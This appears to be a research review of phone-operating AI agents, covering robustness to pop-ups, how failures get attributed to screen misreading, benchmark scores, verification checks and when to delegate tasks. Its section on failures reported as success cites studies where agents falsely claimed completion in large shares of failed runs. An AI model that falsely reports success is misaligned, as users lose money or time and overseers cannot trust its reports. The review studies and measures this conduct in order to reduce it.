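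| Test condition | Before training | Trained without traps | Trained on this trap | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups and similar interruptions | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% | 46.2% |
| Unresponsive phone | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Jump to the home screen | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 27.1% |

Training with pop-ups helped the agent handle them. General improvement can't explain most of the gain, because training without traps raised success on undisturbed tasks just as much but added only 2.1 points when pop-ups appeared. Training with the other two traps made little difference. Gan and colleagues suggest that these traps require the agent to connect several steps, whereas it can handle a pop-up by looking at the current screen. The reward may also have been too sparse, since an agent that rarely recovers has few successes to learn from.

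The version trained on all ten traps did hardly better than the one trained on none. It had the same number of training tasks, spread over ten problems, so more training might have helped. The result is still discouraging for developers, because phones produce many kinds of disturbance and training a separate model for each isn't practical.

These results don't show whether training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of disturbance. The researchers tested each specialist only on the kind it had trained on, and the mixed version had trained on every kind. Even the gain with pop-ups may not extend to new ones. Gan and colleagues describe a single collection of 92 pop-up texts, and if training and testing both drew on it, the model may have learned only those particular pop-ups.

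Testing each of the ten specialists on the other nine traps would have been a simple way to find out whether their training generalizes. Another way is to keep some disturbances out of training. *ENVS* (2026) does this for desktop computers with OSWorld-Noisy, which draws on 153 small programs that create interruptions such as notifications, dialogs and windows that partly cover the target. For phones, the split should separate whole kinds of disturbance, for example by training on adverts and permission requests and testing on crashes and incoming calls. An agent that improved on the test disturbances would have learned more than how to recognise a close button. It would have learned something about returning to its task.

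## How much task failure comes from misreading

Published estimates of how often misreading makes an agent fail vary widely. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, attributes 2 of 63 failed runs (about 3%) to visual or action errors. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found misread screens in 73% of desktop tasks. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how they assigned causes.

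### Why a failed run seldom reveals its cause

Suppose an agent is told to turn on Bluetooth but taps the Wi-Fi tile. The cause could be missing interface knowledge, a misread label, a bad plan or poor aim, and the recorded tap looks the same in all four cases.

The model's written reasoning can help identify the cause of a wrong tap. Choi and colleagues count the tap as a grounding error only if the reasoning names the correct target. If it names a different one, they attribute the error to the model's thinking or its reading of the screen. This method works only if the reasoning matches what the model did, and agents sometimes mention a problem and then tap anyway.

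One error can also lead to another. In one of Choi and colleagues' runs, the agent had to stream a video in the VLC media player. It reached the right dialog but missed the "Play" button, then treated the task as finished. The failure could reasonably be labeled as poor aim, which came first, or as misreading, since a correct reading of the next screen would have given the agent a chance to try again.

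Researchers handle such cases differently. *EgoUseBench* (2026) labels the earliest contributing error that the agent never corrected, while *MobileWeave* (2026) labels the one decisive error. *OSReward* (2026) allows several labels per run. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) has a model rate each possible cause from 0 (absent) to 3 (dominant), with "unknown" as an option. It also has a category for faulty checkers, which matters because the audit of scoring code found that some recorded failures were successes. *GUITAR* (2026) separates failing to recognise whether a task is complete from failing to notice a change on the screen.

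These rules can give the same mistake different names. Suppose the Bluetooth switch is off, but the agent reads it as on and reports success. Going by the published definitions, the labels would probably be:

| Scheme | Probable label |
|---|---|
| *OSReward* | Perception error, perhaps with a planning error for stopping too early |
| Choi and colleagues | Misread screen, perhaps with a thinking error for stopping too early |
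| *EgoUseBench* | Perception error, because the misreading came first |
| *Same Tasks, Different Apps* | Planning error, because the agent stopped early |
| *GUITAR* | Failure to recognise whether the task is complete |

Studies also differ in how they classify missing interface knowledge. *OSReward* counts not knowing the software as a reasoning and planning error, so a study that uses its categories could report many planning failures that a short explanation of the app would fix.

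A stronger test would correct the misreading, change nothing else and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeded, the misreading had caused the failure, but if it still failed, the misreading might have been one of two mistakes that were each enough to cause failure. The closest result on phones is from iOSWorld, where adding the accessibility tree removed about 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, though better reading accounts for only part of that reduction.

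### Several faults in the same run

Choi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld. A judging model built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then read the records and assigned any of four labels that applied:

- Cognitive failure: the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has succeeded.
- Visual state misunderstanding: it misreads the visible screen, for example by thinking that a menu is open.
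- Hidden operation blindness: it misses an operation that only another action would reveal, such as a command inside a menu. Keyboard shortcuts also count.
- Grounding error: it chooses the right target but misses it.

The researchers then gave the agent a "visual memory" that retrieved screenshots from recordings of similar tasks. One version used full screenshots, and another used crops of the area that each recorded action had changed. Their full method, AGMem, also retrieved only steps relevant to the current part of the task and added examples of how to recover from errors.

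| | No memory | Full screenshots | Crops | AGMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |

Without memory, the four error rates total 250%, so the average task had 2.5 error labels. The 73.1% therefore measures how often a misreading occurred somewhere in a run, not how often it determined the outcome.

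With full screenshots, misreading fell by only 3.5 points, which is within sampling error for 316 tasks. Cognitive failures fell by 7.6 points, but missed hidden operations rose by 11.7 and grounding errors by 8.6. Choi and colleagues suggest that full screenshots help the agent see where it is in a task but distract it with irrelevant detail. Alternatively, an agent that gets further may have more chances to make other mistakes.

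The percentages fit counts out of all 316 tasks, so AGMem reduced the number of tasks with a misreading from 231 to 102. But the agent completed only about 28 more tasks. If the misreadings were all in failed runs, the number of failures without one rose from about 27 to about 128, so most of the runs that no longer contained a misreading must have failed for some other reason. This is only a rough test of how much failure misreading causes, because AGMem changed several things at once and a model assigned the labels. Still, it suggests that eliminating misreading alone would rescue far fewer than 73% of tasks.

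The results also varied greatly with the type of task. On 50 web tasks from the WebForge benchmark, the same model made grounding errors in 70.0% of tasks and missed hidden operations in only 8.0%. Choi and colleagues point out that web pages have many small targets but usually show their controls directly, while desktop programs hide commands in menus. None of their benchmarks used phones.

### Faults outside the model

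*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls interface perception the primary obstacle on phones. Its benchmark, DailyDroid, has 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, each attempted every task twice, once with only a text version of the screen, taken from Android's accessibility data, and once with that text plus a screenshot. The first author reviewed all the failed runs and developed the failure categories from recurring problems.

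The table combines the two models, which makes 150 runs for each kind of input.

| Result | Text only | Text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 42 | 49 |
| Failure: software could not retrieve the interface | 52 | 52 |
| Failure: software did not identify a needed element | 13 | 13 |
| Failure: model predicted the wrong action | 17 | 10 |
| Failure: software could not carry out the action | 12 | 8 |
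| Failure: agent reached the step limit | 3 | 8 |
| Failure: confusing interface design | 5 | 5 |
| Failure: model misjudged a step or the task's completion | 4 | 3 |
| Failure: impossible or ambiguous task | 2 | 2 |

Missing or incomplete interface data caused 130 of the 209 failures, or 62%. Most of these failures were not misreadings by the model. In Google Books, for example, the search bar was absent from the text. Screenshots sometimes showed the model what to do next, but the software could act only on elements listed in the text. Adding screenshots therefore did not change the number of failures from either missing or incomplete data.

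Most of the model's own misreadings are among the 27 wrong predictions, which make up 13% of all failures. In one, a model confused the last name and phone number fields. The share due to misreading could be lower than 13%, because the category also includes bad choices made after a correct reading. It could also be higher, because people stopped blocked runs after four or five steps, and the model might have misread something later in those runs.

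Screenshots seem to have reduced wrong predictions from 17 to 10, though the numbers are small. The overall gain of seven successes is within sampling error, and screenshots made successful runs about 25 times as expensive. These results don't show how either model would do with screenshots alone, because the agent's software couldn't run without the text.

Faulty software can also make a model look as if it has misread the screen. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied 40 open-source agents. They started with about 2,000 reports from users and developers, confirmed 99 defects, and then looked for the same mistakes in the other agents. This gave them 335 defects:

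| Where the defect arose | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | 26.3% |
| Preparing and checking the next step | 104 | 31.0% |
| Carrying out the action | 82 | 24.5% |
| Reporting the result | 61 | 18.2% |

One desktop agent reported every display to its model as 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever its real size. In the record of a run, the effect could look like poor aim by the model. In another agent, taking a screenshot closed an open dropdown menu before the model could choose an option, so the agent kept reopening it. A reviewer who didn't know about the defect might conclude that the model couldn't tell an open menu from a closed one.

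The published averages imply that about 80 of the 104 defects in the table's second row were in software that let an agent continue without checking whether its actions had changed anything, so the row is not a count of bad plans by models. Other researchers might call this failure a perception or verification error.

Three of the researchers agreed on 95% of their initial labels, so the categories seem clear. But the 26.3% is a share of defects rather than failed tasks, so a defect that appears once a month counts as much as one that makes every run fail. Also, only seven of the 40 agents operated phones.

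### Hard tasks and the reasons they fail

Gong and colleagues conclude that failures on VenusBench-Mobile come mainly from weak perception and memory. They base this on which tasks agents fail, rather than on what went wrong in each run. They rated 149 phone tasks on a four-level scale for each ability the tasks require, then compared agents' success at levels 1–2 with their success at levels 3–4. Each pair in the table gives these two results in that order.

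| Ability | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Average of nine agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 43% / 24% | 30% / 20% | 17.5% / 10.3% |
| Understanding the instruction | 37% / 37% | 28% / 25% | 16.4% / 13.6% |
| Decision | 40% / 35% | 28% / 26% | 18.0% / 13.5% |
| Action | 38% / 27% | 26% / 33% | 15.0% / 16.6% |
| Memory | 41% / 31% | 27% / 27% | 18.4% / 10.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both have their largest gap in perception. A separate model, UI-Venus-72B, found the coordinates for their taps, so their own errors in locating tap targets can't explain this gap.

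But the gap accounts for few failures. The percentages fit 100 tasks with lower perceptual demands and 49 with higher ones. Gemini 3 Pro completed 43 of the 100 and 12 of the 49. If it had done as well on the second group as on the first, it would have completed about nine more tasks, about a tenth of its 94 failures. For GPT-5.1, the same calculation gives about five of 109. Agents can also misread easy screens, so misreading may have caused many more failures than this, but the number can't be determined from the ratings.

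Tasks with screens that are hard to read may also be hard for other reasons. One task with the highest perception rating asks the agent to pause an audio recording between 14 and 16 seconds. An agent that takes several seconds per step could read every screenshot correctly and still miss the two-second window. On tasks that required watching a changing screen, the nine agents averaged only 2.5%, and slow responses may explain part of that.

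### Blaming planning or missing checks

The 3% in *ElderBench* comes from tests of AutoGLM, a phone agent that completed 67 of 130 live tasks. The researchers examined the 63 failures by hand and assigned each a primary cause. In 36 cases (57%), the agent misunderstood an indirect or vague request, or kept looking for a function that wasn't available. Another 21 (33%) were errors in planning or keeping track of the task's state. Four (6%) came from poor awareness of the phone's environment, and two (3%) from visual or action errors.

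The high share of misunderstood requests partly reflects the choice of tasks, since an agent told exactly which switch to change has little chance to misunderstand. The planning category includes agents that repeated finished steps or followed their original plan after the screen had stopped matching it, and some of them may have misread the screen. If all 21 planning failures came from misreading, along with the four environment errors and the two visual ones, misreading would account for 27 of the 63 failures, or 43%. The real share is probably well below that, because the planning category also includes skipped steps, but it could easily be several times the 3% classed as visual errors.

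Liu and colleagues blame many failures under disturbances on agents that don't check whether an action worked before continuing. These failures are hard to distinguish from misreading, because an agent that never checks can leave the same record as one that checks but misreads the result. The remedies differ, because an instruction to compare the screens might help the first agent but not the second.

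Researchers can check whether a model couldn't read the decisive screen, or could read it but didn't use what it saw, by showing it the screenshot from the failed step and asking about it. Sui and colleagues did this with the agent that chose eggs instead of pizza. Doing the same for every failed run would show how often each problem occurs. A correct answer would be weaker evidence that the model could read the screen if the question pointed to the detail the agent had overlooked.

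*Plover* (2026), which studies ways for users to steer an agent through its plan, comes closer to testing the causes of failure by repairing errors. It found perception errors in 7 of 26 cases and misinterpretations of dialogs or documents in 5. Targeted corrections could repair these errors, but failures that began with a bad plan and spread through later steps were much harder to repair, because correcting one step left the rest of the plan wrong. The sample is small, but it shows why counting errors isn't enough, since two runs with one misreading each may not be equally easy to repair.

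Differences between models seem to explain less of the disagreement than differences in tasks, inputs and coding rules. In DailyDroid, GPT-4o and o4-mini had similar totals for missing interface data, but o4-mini made fewer wrong predictions (10 versus 17) and reached the ten-step limit more often (10 times versus once) because it spent more steps correcting itself. Some of those step-limit failures might have become successes with a longer limit. When Choi and colleagues changed the benchmark but kept the same model and judge, the order of their results changed completely. In *ElderBench*, moving one ambiguous category could change the share of failures attributed to misreading by more than 30 percentage points.

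The evidence supports only a wide range for the share of phone task failures caused by the model's misreading. The share is probably higher than the 3% in *ElderBench*, but neither DailyDroid nor VenusBench-Mobile shows that misreading causes most failures. Researchers could narrow the range by applying two coding schemes to the same failed runs and then correcting the suspected misreadings.

### Current scores on phone tasks

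AndroidWorld is now too easy to distinguish the strongest agents from one another. By late 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had completed 94.8% of the benchmark's tasks, and the top score was 97.4%, compared with 80.0% for people. The software around a model makes a large difference. In the hidden-state study described earlier, the newer GPT-5.4 completed only 56.0% with a simpler agent.

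*MobileWorld*, by Kong, Zhang and colleagues, is a harder test with 201 tasks in 20 apps. Its tasks average 27.8 steps, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld, and 62.2% involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. Of these tasks, 117 need only the phone's interface. Others require the agent to ask the user for missing information or to use outside tools.

The MobileWorld team later tested five models that chose both the action and its coordinates, without a separate grounding model. In August, *Qwen-UI-Agent* (Kira, 2026) reported a much higher score for a new Alibaba model and stated how far it led Claude Opus 4.8. Both scores are consistent with testing on the 117 interface-only tasks.

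| Model | MobileWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.7% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is about four tasks. The MobileWorld team also found that the number of earlier screenshots in the input could greatly affect performance, and that the effect differed between models. The team left out GPT-5 because of its relatively weak grounding. When Kira wrote, Alibaba had not released Qwen-UI-Agent publicly.

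Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than every model in the table, the models whose failures Choi, Zhang, Gong and their colleagues studied, and the *ElderBench* study. Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0* covers recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it tests how well they write Android software, not how well they operate a phone. *MobileWeave* uses GPT-6 Astra to label the failures of two much smaller models. The newest models may well misread less often than the ones in these studies, but misreadings could still make up a larger share of their failures if their planning has improved faster than their reading of screens.

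### What a high success rate shows about reading

A high success rate limits how often an agent can make a fatal misreading. Suppose a task depends on k separate readings, and each has a chance u of going wrong without the agent ever correcting it. If these errors are independent and each one ruins the task, the success rate can't exceed

(1 − u)ᵏ.

With a success rate of 82.1% and ten important readings per task, the misreading rate per reading, u, can be at most 1 − 0.821^(1/10), or about 2%. If some tasks fail for other reasons, the limit is lower.

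Counting only uncorrected misreadings may greatly understate how often an agent misreads the screen. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten misreadings, an uncorrected rate of 2% means an original rate of about 20%. An agent that opens the wrong page, recognises the mistake and goes back can get the same final score as one that read the screen correctly the first time. But recovery takes extra steps, and the agent can't take back a message it has already sent.

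The scoring also hides some mistakes. MobileWorld scores about 84% of its tasks by checking an app's database or the phone's local storage. These checks are good at confirming the final result but may miss errors made along the way. An agent that turns Bluetooth off by mistake and then turns it back on could pass a check of the final setting.

Agents can also succeed without reading the screen's state. If a switch starts in the wrong position, tapping it is correct whether or not the agent has looked at it. In the live switch test described earlier, an agent that could find the right page but always tapped the switch could have completed 16 of the 20 tasks. A benchmark's success rate is a weak measure of reading unless the usual action is wrong in enough of its tasks.

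Repeating a task under different conditions can expose some lucky successes. Gong and colleagues made five versions of 20 tasks: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a dark theme and a tablet layout. Gemini 3 Pro completed 7 of the 20 originals, but only 3 tasks in all five versions. It also completed 7 tasks with the dark theme and 6 with the tablet layout. Gong and colleagues conclude that small changes are often enough to make agents fail. But some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, as with the interrupted tasks in D-GARA.

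If researchers labelled every misreading in successful runs as well as failed ones, they could report how often agents misread and how often misreading causes failure. For each misreading, they would note whether the agent corrected it, succeeded without correcting it, or failed because of it.

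## What would justify relying on a phone agent

Uncorrected errors of any kind, including misreadings, make longer tasks more likely to fail. If a phone agent has an independent 2% chance at each step of making an uncorrected error that ruins the task, it completes 90% of 5-step tasks, 67% of 20-step tasks (0.98²⁰) and 36% of 50-step tasks. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly multiply per-step success rates to explain why agents that get most steps right can still fail most tasks.

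Real errors cluster in hard tasks, which changes the share of tasks an agent finishes without error. If nine tasks in ten have a 1% chance of error per step and the tenth has an 11% chance, the average is still 2%. Over 20 steps, the agent would then finish about 82% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones without error, or 75% overall.

*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of clustering in a phone agent of the same name, which users install as an Android app. The researchers ran the agent three times on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and it succeeded 86.5% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 65% of them in all three runs. It actually completed 82%, so its failures fell largely on the same tasks.

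A user can therefore learn more from an agent's record on one particular task than from its overall success rate. The record has to be long, though, because even thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. An app update could also make the record out of date.

Task success also depends on whether the agent can recover from errors. If the agent in the first example detected and corrected half of its remaining errors, its success rate on 20-step tasks would rise from 67% to 82%.

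### Failures reported as success

Two agents with the same success rate can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on whether they report their failures. If an agent says it couldn't set an alarm, the user can set it by hand, but if it wrongly reports success, the user may oversleep.

False reports make up a large share of failures in several recent studies. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested computer agents on tasks such as working with shared files, and *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. The Coati counts below are inferred from its published percentages.

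| Agent | Setting | Failed runs reported as success |
|---|---|---|
| Coati without its checks | Phone | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Coati with its checks | Phone | 16 of 47 (34%) |
| ParaGUI | Computer | 111 of 125 (89%) |
| Claude Code | Robot | 82.1% |
| Codex | Robot | 70.9% |

When Coati marks the task as finished, a second model call checks the result by comparing the task with the current screen and the last result screen from every other app the agent used. If the check finds something missing, the agent has to continue.

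Coati's completion reports were false 8.0% of the time without its checks and 5.4% of the time with them, a difference within sampling error. The audit results are more encouraging, because the agent went on to complete 40 of the 61 tasks whose reports the audit rejected in three trials. Some of those 40 may already have been complete when the audit rejected the reports.

The checks also seem to leave more successful runs without an accepted completion report. The published figures imply that this happened in about 18 of Coati's 301 successful runs, compared with 1 of 104 without the checks. A user who is told that a successful order failed may place it again.

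Some false reports got past the audit because the screen didn't show the mistake. In one task, the camera's shutter didn't respond to the agent's taps, but the screen didn't reveal this because a viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. In another, an earlier version of the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app. It hid one of six and reported success, and the report passed the audit because the other five were further down the list. Ying and colleagues then gave the audit a record of which items the agent had handled and whether it had reached the end of the list, after which the agent succeeded in all five runs.

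### What a mistake costs

Whether an agent is worth using depends on what each outcome costs. The average gain per task is

(success rate × time saved) − (reported failure rate × its cost) − (false report rate × its cost).

With its checks on, Coati succeeded in 86.5% of runs, failed without claiming success in 8.9%, and falsely reported success in 4.6%. If a success saves two minutes, a reported failure wastes one minute, and a false report takes 30 minutes to discover and fix, the agent would save the user only about 16 seconds per task on average. If it had reported failure in 12 of the 16 runs where it falsely reported success, the average saving would rise to about 76 seconds, even though it would have completed no more tasks.

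This way of weighing errors suits those that a user can undo, such as a wrong alarm or an unwanted item in a shopping basket. A payment may be hard to recover, and a user can't take back a message once the recipient has read it. A mistaken change to a privacy setting may be only partly reversible. The user can turn location sharing off again, but can't take back the locations that the phone has already shared.

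If a phone agent saves two minutes per payment but a wrong payment takes ten hours to sort out, the agent saves time overall only if fewer than one payment in 300 goes wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 900 payments in a row without an error. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks of all kinds, so even a perfect score would be far too little evidence.

### Why a second look can repeat the mistake

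Checking helps most when the check fails for different reasons than the agent does. Let u be the chance that the agent misreads a switch, and m the chance that the check misses this error. The chance that the error goes unnoticed is

u × m.

If the agent misreads 5% of switches and an independent check misses 5% of those errors, only 0.25% of switches are misread without anyone noticing. But if the same model checks its own work and repeats 80% of its errors, such as reading a grey switch as "on", the figure is 4%, so the check catches only a fifth of the errors. A model may well repeat its errors because it uses the same vision encoder and learned conventions both times.

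A second check can still help when the agent has ignored evidence that it could have read. In an analysis of 23 robot tasks, *RUIBench* gave a fresh judge only the final frames that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. This suggests that many false reports come from poor use of the evidence rather than an inability to perceive it, though it is uncertain how far the result applies to phones.

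| Check | What it can catch | Where it is unavailable or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same model looks again | Oversights and premature reports of success | It may repeat its own misreading, and it can't see what the screenshots leave out |
| Another model looks | Misreadings peculiar to the first model | Different models can share mistakes, and both depend on the same screenshots |
| Accessibility tree | A misread switch or value | Some games, custom drawings and embedded web pages expose little or nothing, and entries can be missing or out of date |
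| Direct system state | A wrong setting, even when the screen looks right | An ordinary app can't read other apps' private data, and the phone may not know whether a shop accepted an order |

The agent's own software can also interfere with the tree. Coati shows its progress in a window on top of the app. When that window could receive touches, Android marked the elements underneath as invisible, and the agent could read only 2 of 63. Letting touches pass through the window restored 62 of them.

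The best check on a phone agent's work is the system state, where it is available. In one AndroidWorld task, Coati tapped the end of the brightness slider, and the slider looked full. Only the stored value showed that the setting was slightly below the maximum. Even a direct check fails if it reads the wrong location. Ying and colleagues dropped a camera task from one experiment because their checking code had read the wrong folder.

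### Checking before and after each action

A check at the end of a task comes too late to prevent a wrong payment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues therefore built a phone agent that checks the screen before and after every action (*UIAnchor*, 2026).

Before acting, UIAnchor calculates a confidence score between 0 and 1. Sixty percent of the score measures how well the planned target matches the text and labels on the screen. The rest measures whether the situation allows the action, for example whether the right app is open and no dialog is blocking it. The agent acts if the score is at least 0.7 and makes a new plan if it is 0.3 or lower. In between, it acts and records the action for possible review later. Acting on an intermediate score may be reasonable for opening a menu, but it would be a poor rule for sending money.

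After acting, the agent compares the new screen with the previous one and decides which of four outcomes occurred: the action completed the current part of the task, it worked but more remains, it led to the wrong place, or it changed nothing. In the last two cases, the agent can go back, choose another action or reopen the app.

The model that makes this comparison and the one that chooses actions share a frozen vision encoder, so they could misread a switch in the same way. But the comparison also uses evidence from outside the screenshots, because UIAnchor hooks into Android's internal functions to record brief messages that might vanish between screenshots. It does this with LSPosed, a tool that normally requires the owner to unlock the phone's protected system software, so most customers couldn't use this part.

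Adding the checks raised success on AndroidWorld from 62.9% to 67.2%, or about five more tasks. On 37 tasks in unfamiliar apps, the checks raised success from 50.4% to 61.1%, or about four more tasks. Both gains are small enough to be partly luck, though success rose in both tests.

The agent takes 2.7 seconds per step with help from a server with two graphics cards, and 4.7 seconds with help from a small computer nearby. Both times are shorter than those of the larger models in the comparison, mainly because UIAnchor uses a small model and shorter inputs. Zhou and colleagues did not time the agent with the checks switched off, so it is unknown how much time the checks add.

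*PrecogUI* tries to anticipate problems before acting. It stores earlier failures and successes, and a small model predicts the type and position of each element on the next screen. Simple rules reject an action if the predicted screen looks like a pop-up or a blank page. After the action, the agent checks how much the layout changed and whether the new screen makes sense for the task.

On long tasks with added disturbances, the success rate rose from 41.5% to 52.1% with the memory, to 61.8% with the predictions and to 68.4% with the final controller. On undisturbed tasks, the three parts together raised it from 70.9% to 79.2%. The paper acknowledges that looking ahead adds delay and computation but doesn't measure either.

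Small changes remain a weakness. In 8.6% of test steps, a correct action hardly changed the layout, and in 5.2%, a wrong action changed it a lot. Even with all its safeguards, the agent misjudged 18.3% of the first group and 12.7% of the second. These misjudgments make up about 2.2% of all steps, close to the 2% in the calculation at the start, although the agent may correct some of them later.

Switches fall into the first group. Turning on Bluetooth leaves every element's type and position the same, so the layout comparison alone would suggest that the tap had failed. Unless the model's reading of the screen corrected this, the agent would tap again and turn Bluetooth off. Coati avoids this problem on its faster route by comparing the pixels on and around the target, which can detect a switch's knob moving and takes no extra model call.

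Recovery has limits too. On three sets of long tasks, *PrecogUI* started a recovery in 12.4% to 18.6% of runs, and about 70% to 73% of those runs then resumed successfully. Some of the others had to restart from the beginning. The researchers excluded purchases and messages from their tests of the agent acting alone, and they recommend that users explicitly confirm such actions.

### Asking when unsure

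Cheng and colleagues trained OS-Kairos to give each proposed action a confidence score from 1 to 5 and to ask for help if the score was below 4. For the training data, GPT-4o scored the actions of an existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, on real phones, and the researchers then checked and refined the results. The agent therefore learned to predict the scores another model would give its actions, which isn't quite the same as learning when it is wrong.

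In the researchers' own test, the agent's decision to ask for help or go ahead matched the labels on 86.9% of steps. When it went ahead, it was right to do so 96.4% of the time, and when it asked, it needed help just over 70% of the time. The paper's formal definitions of these measures contradict its explanations, so this paragraph follows the explanations.

If that reading is right, the three figures imply that the agent asked for help on at least 36% of steps, or about twice in a five-step task. It also went ahead on some steps where it should have asked. If such mistakes were independent, an agent that took 13 steps of a 20-step task alone would have about a 62% chance of avoiding them all.

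OS-Kairos completed 88.2% of the recorded tasks, compared with 55.9% for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B after training on the same data. But whenever OS-Kairos asked for help, the test supplied the recorded correct action. A live test on 50 phone tasks gives a better idea of what the help is worth:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos with help from GPT-4o | 32% |
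| OS-Kairos with help from a person | 70% |

Asking a person for help more than doubled the agent's success rate, to 70%, while asking another model helped little. But the person did the hardest parts of the tasks, so the 70% reflects what the agent and the person achieved together. Someone who has to answer two questions for each short task may prefer to do the task without the agent.

The quality of the training labels mattered a lot. When Qwen-VL-Max replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask or go ahead fell from 86.9% to 57.6%. Simply telling OS-Atlas-Pro-7B to ask when necessary didn't work at all.

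Other researchers estimate confidence in single taps. *SafeGround* (2026) has a model predict the same target several times and treats widely scattered points as a sign of uncertainty. It then sets a threshold that limits the expected share of wrong taps among those it accepts. That limit may not hold on apps unlike those used to set the threshold. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026), which proposes a different confidence measure, calls for recalibration when conditions change and warns that the measure is "not a standalone deployment certificate". Both methods assess only whether a tap will land on the intended target, not whether the agent should tap it.

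### What commercial phone agents may do

Besides ByteDance's Doubao phone, customers can buy phones on which Google's Gemini operates apps. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) announced a test version in February for the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro and Samsung Galaxy S26, initially in the United States and Korea. Its examples were booking a ride and reordering a meal.

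The feature has since spread to the Pixel 11 and, recently, to the Pixel 10 in more regions, according to Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*. Singh used it for groceries, food and rides, and found it futuristic but not perfect. In November, Shaik (2026), in *Gemini's AI task automation will work with dozens of apps*, reported a planned expansion on Galaxy phones. That month, Diaz (2026), in *AI Agent Bixby?*, noted that similar abilities for Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, were still a rumour.

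Google has users approve Gemini's work at different points. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* tells users to first give the Google app permission to use screen automation, then review and confirm a plan "if needed". Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini* describes users watching the progress on the screen and tapping to confirm. In May, Kantra (2026) described a single confirming tap at the end of a transaction. According to *Gemini learns to use Android apps on Samsung S26 phones*, an article by the retailer Croma, an early version stopped at the checkout and handed the phone back to the user for payment.

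Approving the agent's plan can catch a misunderstood request, but not a misreading that happens later, inside the app. A confirmation just before payment can catch that misreading if the user sees the app's own checkout page. If the user sees only the agent's summary, and the agent has misread two copies as three, the summary will contain the same error.

Gemini can also work in the background while the user does something else, so the user may not see a mistake as it happens. This makes the final check and the final report more important. For some requests, Gemini connects directly to the app instead of using the screen, so there is no switch or button to misread.

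Coati adds an automatic check before the user would need to step in. When it is about to tap a button such as "Submit", "Send" or "Pay", it has a model check whether the screen shows every value the task requires. In one test, the check stopped an order for two copies when the user wanted three. But the agent goes ahead if the check fails to run, and the check doesn't cover switches, which control many privacy settings.

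### How much to delegate

One argument for wider use is that agents are improving quickly. By October 2026, the top seven entries on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%. Some improvements don't require a new model. An earlier version of Coati scored 72.4%, and simple repairs, such as waiting for an app to finish opening, fixed nine of its 32 failures. Ying and colleagues found that other agents scored well below their published results under AndroidWorld's official step limits, mostly because they ran out of steps. Users who let an agent take more steps may therefore get better results than tests with those limits suggest.

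Confirmation steps strengthen this case because an agent can do most of a task and leave the final commitment to the user. It can fill a basket, draft a message or find the right settings page, and the user can easily correct the result. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers a separate, browser-based agent, gives the example of the agent preparing a coffee order so that the user only has to confirm it.

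The case for limits is that users can't tell from a high success rate how many of the remaining failures are silent, or whether they involve money and private information. A confirmation also protects only a user who reads it. Zhou and colleagues present driving and cycling as situations where a phone agent would be especially useful, but people can't safely inspect a checkout page while doing either. They say that stronger claims about driving or accessibility need dedicated studies. A blind user could check the page with a screen reader, which doesn't rely on the agent's reading of the screenshot, as long as the app labels its elements properly.

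For now, the evidence supports letting agents act alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It is also reasonable to let them change system settings if the software checks the stored value afterwards. Agents should still get the user's approval, on the app's own screen, before making payments, sending messages or changing what the phone shares. To justify removing that step, an agent's maker could publish the number of false reports and wrong commitments per thousand tasks, separately for each kind of action and each version of the agent.
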